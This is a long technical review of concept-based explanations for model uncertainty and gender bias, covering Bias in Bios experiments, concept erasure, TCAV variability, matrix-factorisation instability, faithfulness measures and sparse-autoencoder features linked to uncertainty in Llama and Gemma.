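The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019 for studying gender bias. The version in *MUtE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from models, has 399,423 biographies from the web, each labeled with a gender (male or female) and one of 28 occupations. The dataset omits the first sentence of each biography because that sentence names the occupation (*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, 2026). According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), 53.7% of the biographies are about men and 30% are about professors.

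Many of the occupations are mostly male or mostly female, so gender helps predict them. If nine in ten nurses in the training data were women, a classifier would learn to treat "she" as evidence for "nurse" and tend to misclassify male nurses more often.

The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, as Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) point out in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*. A concept that represented only female pronouns should therefore match the labels closely.

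Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of activations, to predict the occupations. They added a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to the last embedding layer so they could factorise its activations. Then they extracted concepts from the biographies that the classifier labelled "physician" and scored each concept's importance in the uncertain and certain groups.

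### Locating a concept in a text

For images, an analyst can look at the patches with the largest amounts of a concept. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) introduced the equivalent for text in *COCKATIEL*, using excerpts instead of patches. An excerpt can be a whole text, a sentence or a clause, but they advise against using just one or two words, because their meaning is usually too unfocused to explain anything.

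The factorisation gives the amount of each concept in an excerpt, but not which words account for it. To find these words, Jourdan and colleagues mask one word or clause at a time, run the altered text through the network and compute the amount again, with the concept vectors fixed. The score of a word is

φ = amount with the word − amount without it.

Suppose the sentence "She is a sleep medicine specialist in Boston" contains an amount of 1.0 of some concept:

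| Masked words | Remaining amount | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| sleep medicine specialist | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| in Boston | 1.0 | 0 |

A highlighted version of the sentence would show "She" in the darkest colour and "sleep medicine specialist" in a slightly lighter one. Masking one occurrence at a time can understate the effect of repeated words. If a biography contains "she" five times, masking one leaves four others, and the amount may hardly change.

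The highlighting is also fairly imprecise. Jourdan and colleagues tested it on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. With one of the two settings they tried, the best-matching concepts for each aspect covered 58% of the marked text on average, but 59% of the text highlighted for those concepts was outside the marked passages. A typical concept would do worse. Jourdan and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept's name depends on who looks at the examples.

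### What the concept represents

Concept 6 was the most important concept in the uncertain group. Roberts and colleagues show two excerpts that contain it, and the highlighted words include female pronouns, but also "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist". It had the strongest correlation with the gender labels of any concept, but at R = 0.3, the concept and the labels share only 9% of their variance.

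A correlation of 0.3 can arise in very different ways. Take 1,000 biographies, half of them about women, and treat the concept as either present or absent:

| Kind of concept | Biographies with it | Women among these | Women among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, weakly related to gender | 500 | 325 (65%) | 175 of 500 (35%) |
| Rare, strongly related to gender | 100 | 95 (95%) | 405 of 900 (45%) |

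R is 0.3 in both rows. If the concept is common, it is mostly about something other than gender. If it is rare, it may represent something found almost only in women's biographies, but most women's biographies don't contain it. Neither case fits a general concept of female pronouns, which should appear in nearly every biography of a woman and almost no others. Concept 6 most likely combines gender with medical specialties and perhaps business roles.

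A clearer representation of gender was probably available. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (2025), Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, who also co-wrote *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, trained concept vectors on the gender labels of the same dataset. The vectors identified gender with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91 out of 1. A 2026 study by Schröder and colleagues found that a single linear layer could predict gender almost without error from the embeddings of every language model family they tested. Both studies used models that had not been fine-tuned on occupations, and fine-tuning may weaken the gender signal, so their results are not a direct benchmark for concept 6.

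The 2025 study left out unsupervised extraction, the kind Roberts and colleagues use, because it cannot guarantee that a concept for a sensitive attribute will appear. Unsupervised extraction has the advantage of needing no gender labels, and someone without labels might still have noticed the highlighted pronouns. But Roberts and colleagues had gender labels and used them to confirm the interpretation.

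### Removing the concept

Roberts and colleagues removed concept 6 by rebuilding each biography's activations from the other concepts and running the classifier on the result. Suppose a professor's biography gets a score of 3.0 for "physician" and 2.6 for "professor", and concept 6 contributes 0.8 to the first score and 0.2 to the second. Removing the concept lowers the scores to 2.2 and 2.4, so the prediction changes to "professor".

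The prediction changed for a large proportion of the professors and chiropractors whom the classifier had wrongly labelled as physicians. Roberts and colleagues don't give the number, or report how many real physicians lost the correct label.

This result could occur even if the concept had nothing to do with gender. "Sleep medicine specialist" is good evidence that someone is a physician, whether man or woman. The classifier had labeled every biography in the test "physician", so removing a concept could only keep that label or change it. The labels most likely to change are the borderline ones, which probably include many of the mistakes. Removing almost any concept that supports "physician" might therefore correct the labels of some professors and chiropractors.

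Roberts and colleagues offer one piece of evidence specific to gender. Among the people whose predictions the concept influenced, the proportions of men and women differed from those in their occupations as a whole. They cautiously suggest that this could indicate gender bias in BERT. But professors whose biographies resemble a physician's may work mostly in medicine, where the proportion of women may differ from that among all professors. A more informative comparison would be with professors who were also mislabelled as physicians but whose predictions did not change.

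Some of the changes may not come from concept 6, because rebuilding the activations can change a prediction even with all the concepts included. The proper baseline is therefore the prediction from the full reconstruction. Roberts and colleagues don't specify whether they used this baseline or the original prediction.

They also report how the labels changed but not whether the uncertainty rose or fell, which the importance score alone cannot show.

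### Equalized odds

Roberts and colleagues measured bias with equalized odds. A classifier satisfies this criterion if its error rates are the same for each group, here women and men. For the label "physician", two rates have to match. The true positive rate is the share of physicians who get the label, and the false positive rate is the share of other people who get it. For example:

| Group | Physicians | Correctly labelled | True positive rate | Other people | Wrongly labelled "physician" | False positive rate |
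|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |
| Men | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 900 | 18 | 0.02 |

The gaps are 0.05 and 0.03. One can summarise them by their average, 0.04, or by the larger gap, 0.05. The choice matters because correcting 27 of the 45 mistakes about women would close the second gap and lower the average to 0.025, but leave the larger gap at 0.05. With 28 occupations, one also has to combine the gaps across occupations. Roberts and colleagues don't define their score.

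After they removed concept 6, the score improved by 0.0027. They point out that the intervention affected only one of the 28 labels, and that correcting every false positive for "physician" would have improved the score by 0.0069, so the removal achieved 39% of that gain. This is a reasonable defence of the small improvement. In the example, if only the gaps for "physician" changed, an improvement of 0.015 in their average would shrink to about 0.0005 when averaged over 28 occupations.

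But 0.0069 is not really the best possible result, although the paper describes it that way. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 70 of 100 female professors and 80 of 100 male professors, and mislabels 15 people in each group as physicians. Correcting all 30 of these mistakes raises the rates to 0.85 and 0.95, so the gap is still 0.10. Correcting only the 15 mistakes about women gives 0.85 and 0.80, a gap of 0.05. Fewer corrections can produce a better score, so a gain of 39% does not mean that the removal corrected 39% of the errors.

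Equalized odds can improve when a classifier gets worse. If the classifier mislabeled five more of the male physicians in the table, both true positive rates would be 0.80 and the gap would disappear. A fairness score should therefore come with the accuracy for each group, which Roberts and colleagues don't report. They repeated the image experiments 20 times but give only one result here, so it is unclear whether the improvement of 0.0027 would recur if the fine-tuning were repeated.

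### Choosing the concept by its relation to gender

A more convincing experiment would remove each of the other concepts in turn and record the same score. If several of these removals each improved the score by about 0.003, the link between concept 6 and gender would not explain the gain. The experiment should also test removing a gender direction learned from gender labels. If that reduced the bias more, with no greater loss of accuracy, there would be little reason to search for gender bias through uncertainty when labels are available. Both comparisons should cover more occupations than "physician".

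The closest published work is *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023), which shares several authors with *COCKATIEL*. *TaCo* splits the activations into 20 concepts and scores each one for its effect on predicting gender and its effect on predicting occupation. It removes concepts starting with those that have the highest ratio of gender score to occupation score, then retrains the final classifier. For example, a concept that scored 0.3 for gender and 0.05 for occupation, a ratio of 6, would be removed before one that scored 0.3 for gender and 0.4 for occupation, a ratio of 0.75. Concept 6 might well resemble the second of these, since it includes a medical specialty.

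Jourdan and colleagues tested four language models on Bias in Bios and averaged the results over five runs. They compared their method, TaCo, with INLP, RLACE and LEACE, which aim to prevent a linear classifier from recovering gender. After RLACE or LEACE, a small neural network could still recover it. The best versions of TaCo made recovering gender much harder while keeping most of the accuracy on occupations. Gender can't become completely unpredictable in this dataset without making occupation predictions worse, because a person's occupation is a clue to their gender.

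They also tried deleting the explicit gender words from the biographies, but RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, could still predict gender with over 90% accuracy. Removing a concept that represents some of the pronouns is therefore unlikely to remove gender from the classifier. TaCo has not solved the problem of mixed concepts either. Jourdan and colleagues list as a limitation that a concept may contain information about both gender and occupation.

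These results show that choosing concepts by their relation to gender can work, but they don't provide the missing comparison. TaCo measures how well another model can predict gender, while Roberts and colleagues measure differences in error rates. A classifier could have equal error rates even if its activations revealed everyone's gender.

Other recent studies use test data that make reliance on gender easier to detect. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) varies how strongly gender predicts the label "professor" in the training data, then removes the link in the test data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which suppresses features of a sparse autoencoder, uses training data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, and test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.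 A classifier that relies on gender will do badly on such a test, and removing gender should make it more accurate. Concept 6 could be tested the same way.

No published study seems to have compared concepts chosen through uncertainty with concepts chosen for their relation to gender. Uncertainty may also be a poor guide to bias, because a biased classifier can be confident. If it labels a male nurse "physician" with a probability of 0.98, his biography belongs to the certain group, and a search of the uncertain group will miss it. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B, a language model, was often highly confident in its wrong answers on a test of gender and occupation. The fairness metric equalized odds did not reveal this problem because it counts errors without considering the model's confidence in them.

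## Whether concept explanations are stable and faithful

Roberts and colleagues report their gender-related concept from a single fine-tuned network, and a second training run might have produced a different concept. An explanation is stable if it stays mostly the same when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as a random seed. It is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes. The two properties need separate tests, because a method that returned "fur" for every image would be stable but usually wrong. Researchers have run such tests on concept explanations of ordinary predictions, but apparently not of uncertainty. Some of the results also apply to explanations of uncertainty.

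### A steady vector with an unsteady score

A concept activation vector changes a little with every random draw of comparison examples. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They tested this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, training 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300 and repeating the procedure ten times. The variance fell roughly as predicted in all four cases. The variance of a single image's sensitivity to the concept falls at the same rate.

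The TCAV score often does not. In most settings its variance stayed about the same however many random examples they used. The score is the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity, so it depends only on signs. Suppose a network has two activations, and two random draws give vectors that point one degree to either side of (1, 0). For ten zebra pictures the sensitivities might be:

| Gradient of the zebra score | Pictures | Sensitivity, draw 1 | Sensitivity, draw 2 |
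|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| (−1, 0) | 3 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The vector has hardly moved, and the average sensitivity changes only from +0.007 to −0.007, but the TCAV score drops from 0.7 to 0.3. More random examples might shrink the angle to a tenth of a degree, but the sign for those four pictures would still depend on which side of (1, 0) the vector fell. Wenkmann and Garreau call such inputs "borderline points".

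They propose averaging the scores of several independent runs. If the two draws in the example are equally likely, the score from one run has a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging 16 runs reduces this to 0.05, and the average is centred on 0.5, which indicates no consistent effect. So Kim and colleagues were right to repeat the training many times. Someone who needs a stable vector, for example to remove a bias, should instead put all the random examples into one run. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend computing that vector as the difference between the average activations of the two sets, which also needs the least computation of the methods they tried.

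This problem would be worse for a TCAV score for uncertainty. With two labels, the derivative of the entropy changes sign where the labels are equally probable. For a concept that raises one label's score at a rate of 1, the derivative is +0.014 bits when that label has a probability of 0.49 and −0.014 bits when it has a probability of 0.51. A few different dropout passes could move the probability that far, so the most uncertain inputs would all be borderline points. Roberts and colleagues avoid this jump by averaging the sizes of the effects instead of counting signs.

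### Choosing different comparison examples

The 1/N result covers repeated draws from the same collection of random examples. It doesn't cover a change of collection, which can matter much more. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the vector as a random quantity and derive its average and spread. For a vector computed as a difference of averages, they get

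expected vector = μ_concept − μ_other

covariance = Σ_concept/n_concept + Σ_other/n_other,

where μ is the average activation of a set, Σ its covariance and n the number of examples. More examples reduce the covariance but leave the expected vector where it was. If striped pictures average (3, 2) and the comparison photographs average (1, 2), the expected vector for "striped" is (2, 0). If the comparison set is random noise that averages (3, 0), the expected vector is (0, 2), at a right angle to the other one, and no amount of data will bring the two together.

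Schnoor and colleagues also built an attack on TCAV. The attacker chooses whether each class's sensitivities should be positive or negative, and an optimiser adjusts the concept vector to give as many as possible the chosen sign. On a network trained to classify small photographs, two choices of signs gave different distributions of sensitivities for the same three classes. They present this as a worst case. The attack works on activations inside the network, so it doesn't show how much someone could change the sensitivities just by choosing misleading photographs.

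The choice of comparison images matters in honest work too. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024) looked for clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, in a network that recognises melanoma. With random images for comparison, the linear classifiers that define the concept vectors were only 50–65% accurate, not much better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. But a vector for "irregular streaks" trained against images with no streaks may represent streaks in general.

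Matrix factorisation uses no comparison set to find its concepts, so neither the variance result nor the attack applies directly to Roberts and colleagues' method. But the method still depends on the rest of the collection through f, the score for belonging to the uncertain group. With the two bell curves used earlier, centred on 0.2 and 1.2 bits, a picture at 0.8 bits scores 0.75 and belongs to the uncertain group. If the certain pictures averaged 0.6 bits instead, the same picture would score 0.34 and its patches would go into the certain bank, even though the classifier had not changed.

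### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Nicolson and colleagues studied three further ways a concept vector can mislead. They did much of this work with Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes in which they could control how concepts relate to classes.

Vectors for the same concept in different layers may lead to different conclusions. Agreement between layers can be measured as |2(q − 0.5)|, where q is the share of layers in which the TCAV score lies above the average for random vectors. The result is 1 if all the layers agree, 0.5 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. Agreement was fairly good on average, at 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but 23% of the agreement scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. Roberts and colleagues factorise one layer in each experiment, and it would be easy to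 check whether a neighbouring layer gives the same concepts.

Concepts that occur together can also become entangled, so that one vector represents both. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. The TCAV scores suggested that "red" supported the class "striped triangle", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network labelled all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use redness and that the score came from the entangled vector. But because every red shape in these data is a triangle, the network could have used redness as extra evidence without making any mistakes. Testing it on red striped squares would settle the question.

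Factorisation is no protection against entanglement, as the apparent mixture of gender and medical specialties in one concept suggests.

Finally, a concept vector can depend on position, so one trained on pictures with stripes on the left may respond only to stripes on the left. This should matter less for the method of Roberts and colleagues, because they cut the images into patches before extracting concepts, which discards most of the information about where each patch came from.

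### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

None of these tests shows whether an explanation is faithful. Kumar and Ahuja take that up in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They argue that if an explanation is faithful, one should be able to reproduce the model's output from it, and by a simple calculation, since otherwise a human reader could not do it either. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), estimates the score of class i as

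ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cₖ,

where cₖ is the amount of concept k in the input and αᵢₖ its importance for the class. SURF then compares the estimated scores with the real ones, and the resulting probabilities p̂ with the real probabilities p. The error in the probabilities is ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|, averaged over the test images, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1.

They first tested the measures themselves. The weights of a network's last layer explain that layer perfectly, so a measure should give a worse score when the weights are randomised. SURF did. An older measure, which rebuilds the activations from the concepts, still gave a perfect score when the concepts' importances were random, because it never uses them. Another measure trains a small network to rebuild the activations. With one of two training objectives, it reproduced the right label for 97.6% of the images from completely random concepts,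 but for only 9% from the perfect explanation.

That last result affects some earlier evidence about uncertainty, because Choi and colleagues' detection completeness extends the same measure. The gap they found between concepts learned for the classifier and concepts learned for the detector is still informative, since the measure did distinguish the two. But a completeness of 0.96 does not by itself show that the concepts are faithful, and a run with random concepts would be a useful check.

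Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, with five concepts per class. ICE and CRAFT both use non-negative matrix factorisation, and CRAFT, from *CRAFT* (2022), also scores its concepts with Sobol indices, as Roberts and colleagues do. MCD and HU-MCD describe each concept by several directions instead of one. These are results for a ResNet-50 on about a hundred kinds of object:

| Explanation | Same top label as the model | Error in the probabilities |
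|---|---|---|
| The last layer's own weights | 100% | 0.000 |
| Own weights, random importances | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 1.3% | 0.883 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

The remaining two methods did about as badly as random concepts or worse. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. They suggest this is partly because most methods learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class, so the concepts describe other pictures poorly. Extracting more concepts barely helped CRAFT and ICE, or made them worse.

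CRAFT's result seems partly due to scale. A Sobol index is a share of variance and has no fixed relation to the size of a class score. If the estimated scores are all too small, the probabilities come out nearly even across a hundred labels, which would explain why CRAFT's error is so close to that of random concepts. Rescaling the scores might reduce the error a lot, but a person reading the explanation would not know what factor to use, so the criticism still holds.

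The table's results are more worrying for uncertainty than for predictions. CRAFT reproduced nine in ten labels but got almost none of the probabilities right. A surrogate that outputs (0.95, 0.05) where the model outputs (0.55, 0.45) has the right label, but its entropy is 0.29 bits instead of 0.99.

SURF does not apply directly to the explanations of Roberts and colleagues, because their importances are for f rather than for class scores. One could adapt it by estimating the log-odds of f from a sum of the concept amounts, weighted by importance, and checking that random concepts do worse. Their explanations would probably fail this test, since Sobol indices have no sign and a sum weighted by them cannot represent a concept that lowers the uncertainty.

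Their closest approach to a test of faithfulness was to remove the gender-related concept and rerun the classifier. Kumar and Ahuja distrust such tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and may create activations that no real input would produce, where the network's behaviour means little. Removing one concept from a biography seems fairly safe in this respect, but the random masks used to compute a Sobol index seem much less safe because they can remove many concepts at once.

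### Two factorisations of the same activations

Factorisation has a weakness of its own, which is that the same activations can often be split into concepts in several ways. Here are three patches with two activations each, and two pairs of concepts that reproduce them exactly:

| Patch | Activations | Amounts of (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (3, 1) | 1 and 0 | 3 and 1 |
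| Snow | (1, 3) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Fur and snow | (4, 4) | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 |

With the concepts (3, 1) and (1, 3), an analyst would see one concept for fur and one for snow. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), every patch would contain both concepts, and neither would have an obvious name. The importance scores would also differ, because removing a concept would remove something different in each case.

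*Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) gives the general rule. If A = W Vᵀ, then also

A = (W S⁻¹)(S Vᵀ)

for any invertible matrix S, and this is another valid solution whenever both new factors are free of negative entries. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) counts a factorisation as unique if every alternative merely reorders or rescales the concepts. One of the weakest known conditions that guarantee this requires both factors to be "sufficiently scattered", which usually means that they contain many zeros. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), both are unlikely to meet it in practice, and imaging is one of the problem cases. A factorisation that fails the condition may still be unique, but nobody should assume so.

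The usual remedy is to add a preference to the objective, such as for concepts with many zeros or concepts as close together as the data allow. This makes the result more repeatable but no more faithful to the network. In the table, preferring zeros would give (1, 0) and (0, 1), and preferring closeness would give (3, 1) and (1, 3).

*FACE* (2025) instead ties the factorisation to the classifier's predictions, because ordinary factorisation can produce concepts that look meaningful but miss what the model relies on. A version for uncertainty would require the reconstructed activations to give the same entropy as the originals. Sparse autoencoders would not remove the instability, since *Archetypal SAE* (2025) finds their training unstable too.

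The number of concepts also affects stability. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) split a collection of face photographs in two, added noise to one half, and factorised each half with the same number of components and the same random seed. The parts of faces found in the two halves gradually stopped matching as the number of components changed to 72. Roberts and colleagues do not report testing numbers of concepts other than the ones they chose.

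*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) tests stability directly by repeating the extraction on different subsets of the data and comparing the concepts. Roberts and colleagues cite this work for the quality of concepts found by factorisation but do not report the test for their own. Their results contain an indirect sign of stability. Over 20 runs with newly sampled images, the score of the better filter for damaged pictures varied by only ±0.2 or ±0.3 on four of the six kinds of damage. The filter worked about equally well each time on those four, but it may have used different concepts.

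### Putting error bars on the concepts

Another approach accepts that the estimates are noisy and takes the noise into account. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, propose a method called U-ACE. The user supplies a list of concepts in words, and CLIP, a model that can compare images with text, estimates how well each concept matches each image. U-ACE then checks how well the classifier's own activations can reproduce those matches. For one image and one concept, it computes

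amount = cos θ · cos α, margin of error = sin θ · sin α,

where cos θ is CLIP's match and cos α measures how well the classifier encodes the concept. If cos θ is 0.8 and the classifier encodes the concept perfectly, the amount is 0.8 with no error. If cos α is only 0.2, the amount is 0.16 and the margin 0.59. U-ACE finally fits a weighted sum of the amounts to each class score, and pulls the weights of the noisiest concepts hardest towards zero.

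Piratla and colleagues explained one scene classifier twice, using a different collection of photographs each time, and ranked 730 concepts by importance. Between the two rankings, the important concepts moved by an average of 41% of the list's length with TCAV and 19% with U-ACE, which is still about 140 places. They also moved by 41% in the ranking based on human labels of the concepts, so a large part of the change presumably comes from the photographs and not from noise in the method.

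U-ACE and *BaTCAVe* (2024), a Bayesian version of TCAV for robots, estimate how uncertain an *explanation* is, but neither explains why a classifier is uncertain. U-ACE could probably be adapted by fitting its weighted sum to a measure of uncertainty instead of a class score. Each concept would then get a sign and an error bar, both of which Sobol indices lack. However, the adapted method could not find a cause missing from the user's list of concepts. Piratla and colleagues left user studies of U-ACE to later work.

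### Whether people can name what was found

*CRAFT* acknowledges that some extracted concepts are hard to define and that naming them may invite confirmation bias. Several recent studies have put this to people:

- *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 participants whether they could recognise a concept and to describe it in one or two words. It then measured how similar the descriptions of the same concept were, and how similar those of different concepts were. Good concepts should score high on the first measure and low on the second.
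- *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) asked 72 people to spot an image that did not belong among five, and to name concepts or write "no pattern".
- *FaCT* (2025), with 38 complete responses, showed some people the example images with the relevant regions highlighted and others the same images without highlighting.

For text, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) also used the intruder-detection task, and reports that its concepts did better than those of three other methods. It also tested whether the concepts help people understand the model's behaviour. This second test is more demanding, because people may agree on a name for a pattern that the model ignores.

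Nobody seems to have done any of this with concepts from uncertain inputs. Roberts and colleagues named their concepts themselves, and names from independent people would help with cases such as the white wolf's legs. Participants could name concepts from both banks without knowing which bank each came from. They could then predict whether the classifier will be certain about a new picture, as Antorán and colleagues asked their students to do.

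## Features linked to uncertainty inside language models

An analyst who uses matrix factorisation has to extract new concepts for every new collection of uncertain inputs. For several language models, researchers have already published sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each of which supplies tens of thousands of candidate concepts, so the analyst only has to find out which ones are related to uncertainty. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* and reported that suppressing 55 such features made a model slightly more accurate and far less uncertain. The small gain in accuracy is probably real, but the drop in uncertainty is probably not an improvement.

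### How a sparse autoencoder supplies concepts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents a token by a list of activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers. An SAE turns this list, x, into a much longer list z, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training keeps the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while allowing only a few entries of z to be active at once. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the activations. The SAEs for Llama have 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.05 million in total.

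Like non-negative matrix factorisation, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activations from non-negative amounts of learned directions. But it has more directions than an activation vector has dimensions, and the directions may contain negative numbers. It also learns from general text instead of a group of uncertain inputs, so its features need not relate to uncertainty. They are only candidate concepts, because people may not recognise what a feature responds to.

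### Multiple-choice questions as classification

A language model normally chooses the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. After a question with four lettered options, one can keep only its scores for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them into probabilities. The model is then a classifier with four labels, and the entropy of its output lies between 0 and 2 bits.

Multiple-choice questions make both uncertainty and correctness easy to measure, but the model assigns probabilities to the letters that label the answers, not to the answers themselves. A model may split its probability between A and C because both answers are plausible, or because the question's layout makes certain letters more likely. A single pass also gives only the total entropy, so it can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

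### Three kinds of feature

Patel and colleagues used 14,042 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. They looked for features in one half and kept the other half for validation. They called an answer confident if its entropy was in the lowest quarter and uncertain if it was in the highest quarter, and left out the middle half. They then made two comparisons for each feature:

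- To find features related to uncertainty, they compared correct answers that were uncertain with correct answers that were confident.
- To find features related to errors, they compared confident answers that were wrong with confident answers that were correct.

A feature counted if it was more active in the uncertain or wrong group, with p < 0.05 on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values. Patel and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers and 16,384 features per layer.

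| Kind of feature | More active when uncertain | More active when wrong | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | yes | no | 700 | 7,766 |
| Error only | no | yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed ("confounded" in the paper) | yes | yes | 102 | 934 |

The uncertainty-only features differed most between their groups, by more than six standard deviations in some late layers. The other two kinds differed by less than 0.8 standard deviations.

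### What happened when the features were suppressed

To suppress a feature, Patel and colleagues subtract its contribution from the activations of the last token before the answer. If feature i has activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ, the new activations are

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ.

Suppose x is (2, 3.1), and the SAE rebuilds it as (2, 3) from two units of a feature with direction (1, 0) and three units of one with direction (0, 1). Suppressing the first feature subtracts (2, 0) from x, which leaves (0, 3.1). Rebuilding the activations from the remaining feature, as Roberts and colleagues did when they removed a concept from BERT, would give (0, 3) and lose the 0.1 that the SAE failed to reproduce. Patel and colleagues report as a control that the subtraction method changes nothing when it suppresses no features, but this must be true because it then subtracts zero.

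They tested up to five features of each kind per layer, starting with those that differed most between groups. They suppressed each feature individually on the discovery half and kept those whose suppression lowered average entropy without lowering accuracy. Among the mixed features, 55 of 102 passed in Llama and 39 of 198 passed in Gemma. They then suppressed all of a model's selected features together on the validation half. The random control used the same number of features per layer and the same selection rule.

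| Model | Suppressed features | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The gain is about 77 more correct answers out of 7,021 on Llama and about 14 on Gemma. These are net figures, so they don't show how many correct answers became wrong. At the usual 5% significance level, Gemma's gain is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 50 answers switched between right and wrong. For Llama the limit is about 1,500, so its gain is much more likely to be real.

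The Llama features also worked on other datasets without being reselected. Accuracy rose by 0.81 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and by 0.70 on RACE, which tests reading comprehension. Features selected on RACE raised accuracy on MMLU by 0.75 points. The corresponding gains on Gemma were 0.23, 0.63 and 0.16. Entropy fell in all six cases, though by only 0.040 when Gemma's RACE features were applied to MMLU. The consistency of the gains strengthens the evidence, but all three datasets are multiple-choice, so a feature that responded to the layout of the options might transfer just as well.

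Many of the uncertainty-only features are not essential, though some clearly are. Patel and colleagues describe the features as "functionally essential" because suppressing a single one in Llama's layer 31 lowered accuracy by 10.21 points. The largest loss on Gemma was 8.70 points. However, 63 of the 160 features tested on Llama passed the selection rule, and suppressing all 63 together barely changed accuracy while entropy fell by 0.38.

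Of the 137 error-only features tested on Llama, 68% had practically no effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points.

### Lower entropy, but not better calibration

The choice of selection rule made a large difference to accuracy and almost none to entropy. These are the results for Llama's mixed features on the validation half:

| Rule for keeping a feature | Features kept | Change in accuracy | Change in entropy |
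|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy does not fall and entropy falls | 55 | +1.10 points | −0.619 |
| Accuracy does not fall | 59 | +1.18 points | −0.618 |
| Entropy falls | 86 | −10.78 points | −0.603 |

Entropy fell by about 0.6 both when accuracy rose by 1 point and when it dropped by 11, so a fall in entropy is not evidence that the model has become more accurate. Requiring entropy to fall also contributed nothing to the gain in accuracy.

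After the suppression, Llama still got 37% of the answers wrong, but its entropy was 75% lower. Whether this is an improvement depends on calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 80%, about 80 of them should be correct. Patel and colleagues did not measure calibration, but their averages are enough to infer what happened to it on Llama.

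The suppression made Llama more overconfident, by at least 8 percentage points on average if the paper uses natural logarithms. Under that assumption, the average entropy after the suppression was 0.205 nats, or 0.30 bits. A distribution with an entropy of H bits has a largest probability of at least 1 − H/2, so Llama's average confidence in its chosen answer was at least 85%. Only 63% of its answers were right, so it was overconfident by at least 22 points. Before the suppression, the average entropy was 1.19 bits. Entropy is highest for a given top probability when the other three options are equally likely, so the average confidence was at most 76%. With an accuracy of 62%, the model was then overconfident by at most 14 points. Its overconfidence would also have increased if the paper used base-2 logarithms. The same calculation is inconclusive for Gemma.

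A model's uncertainty can also fall without its answers improving. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling three neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of its output by over 3% but changed its prediction loss by only 0.1%. These neurons mostly affect how spread out the probabilities are, not which tokens the model ranks highest.

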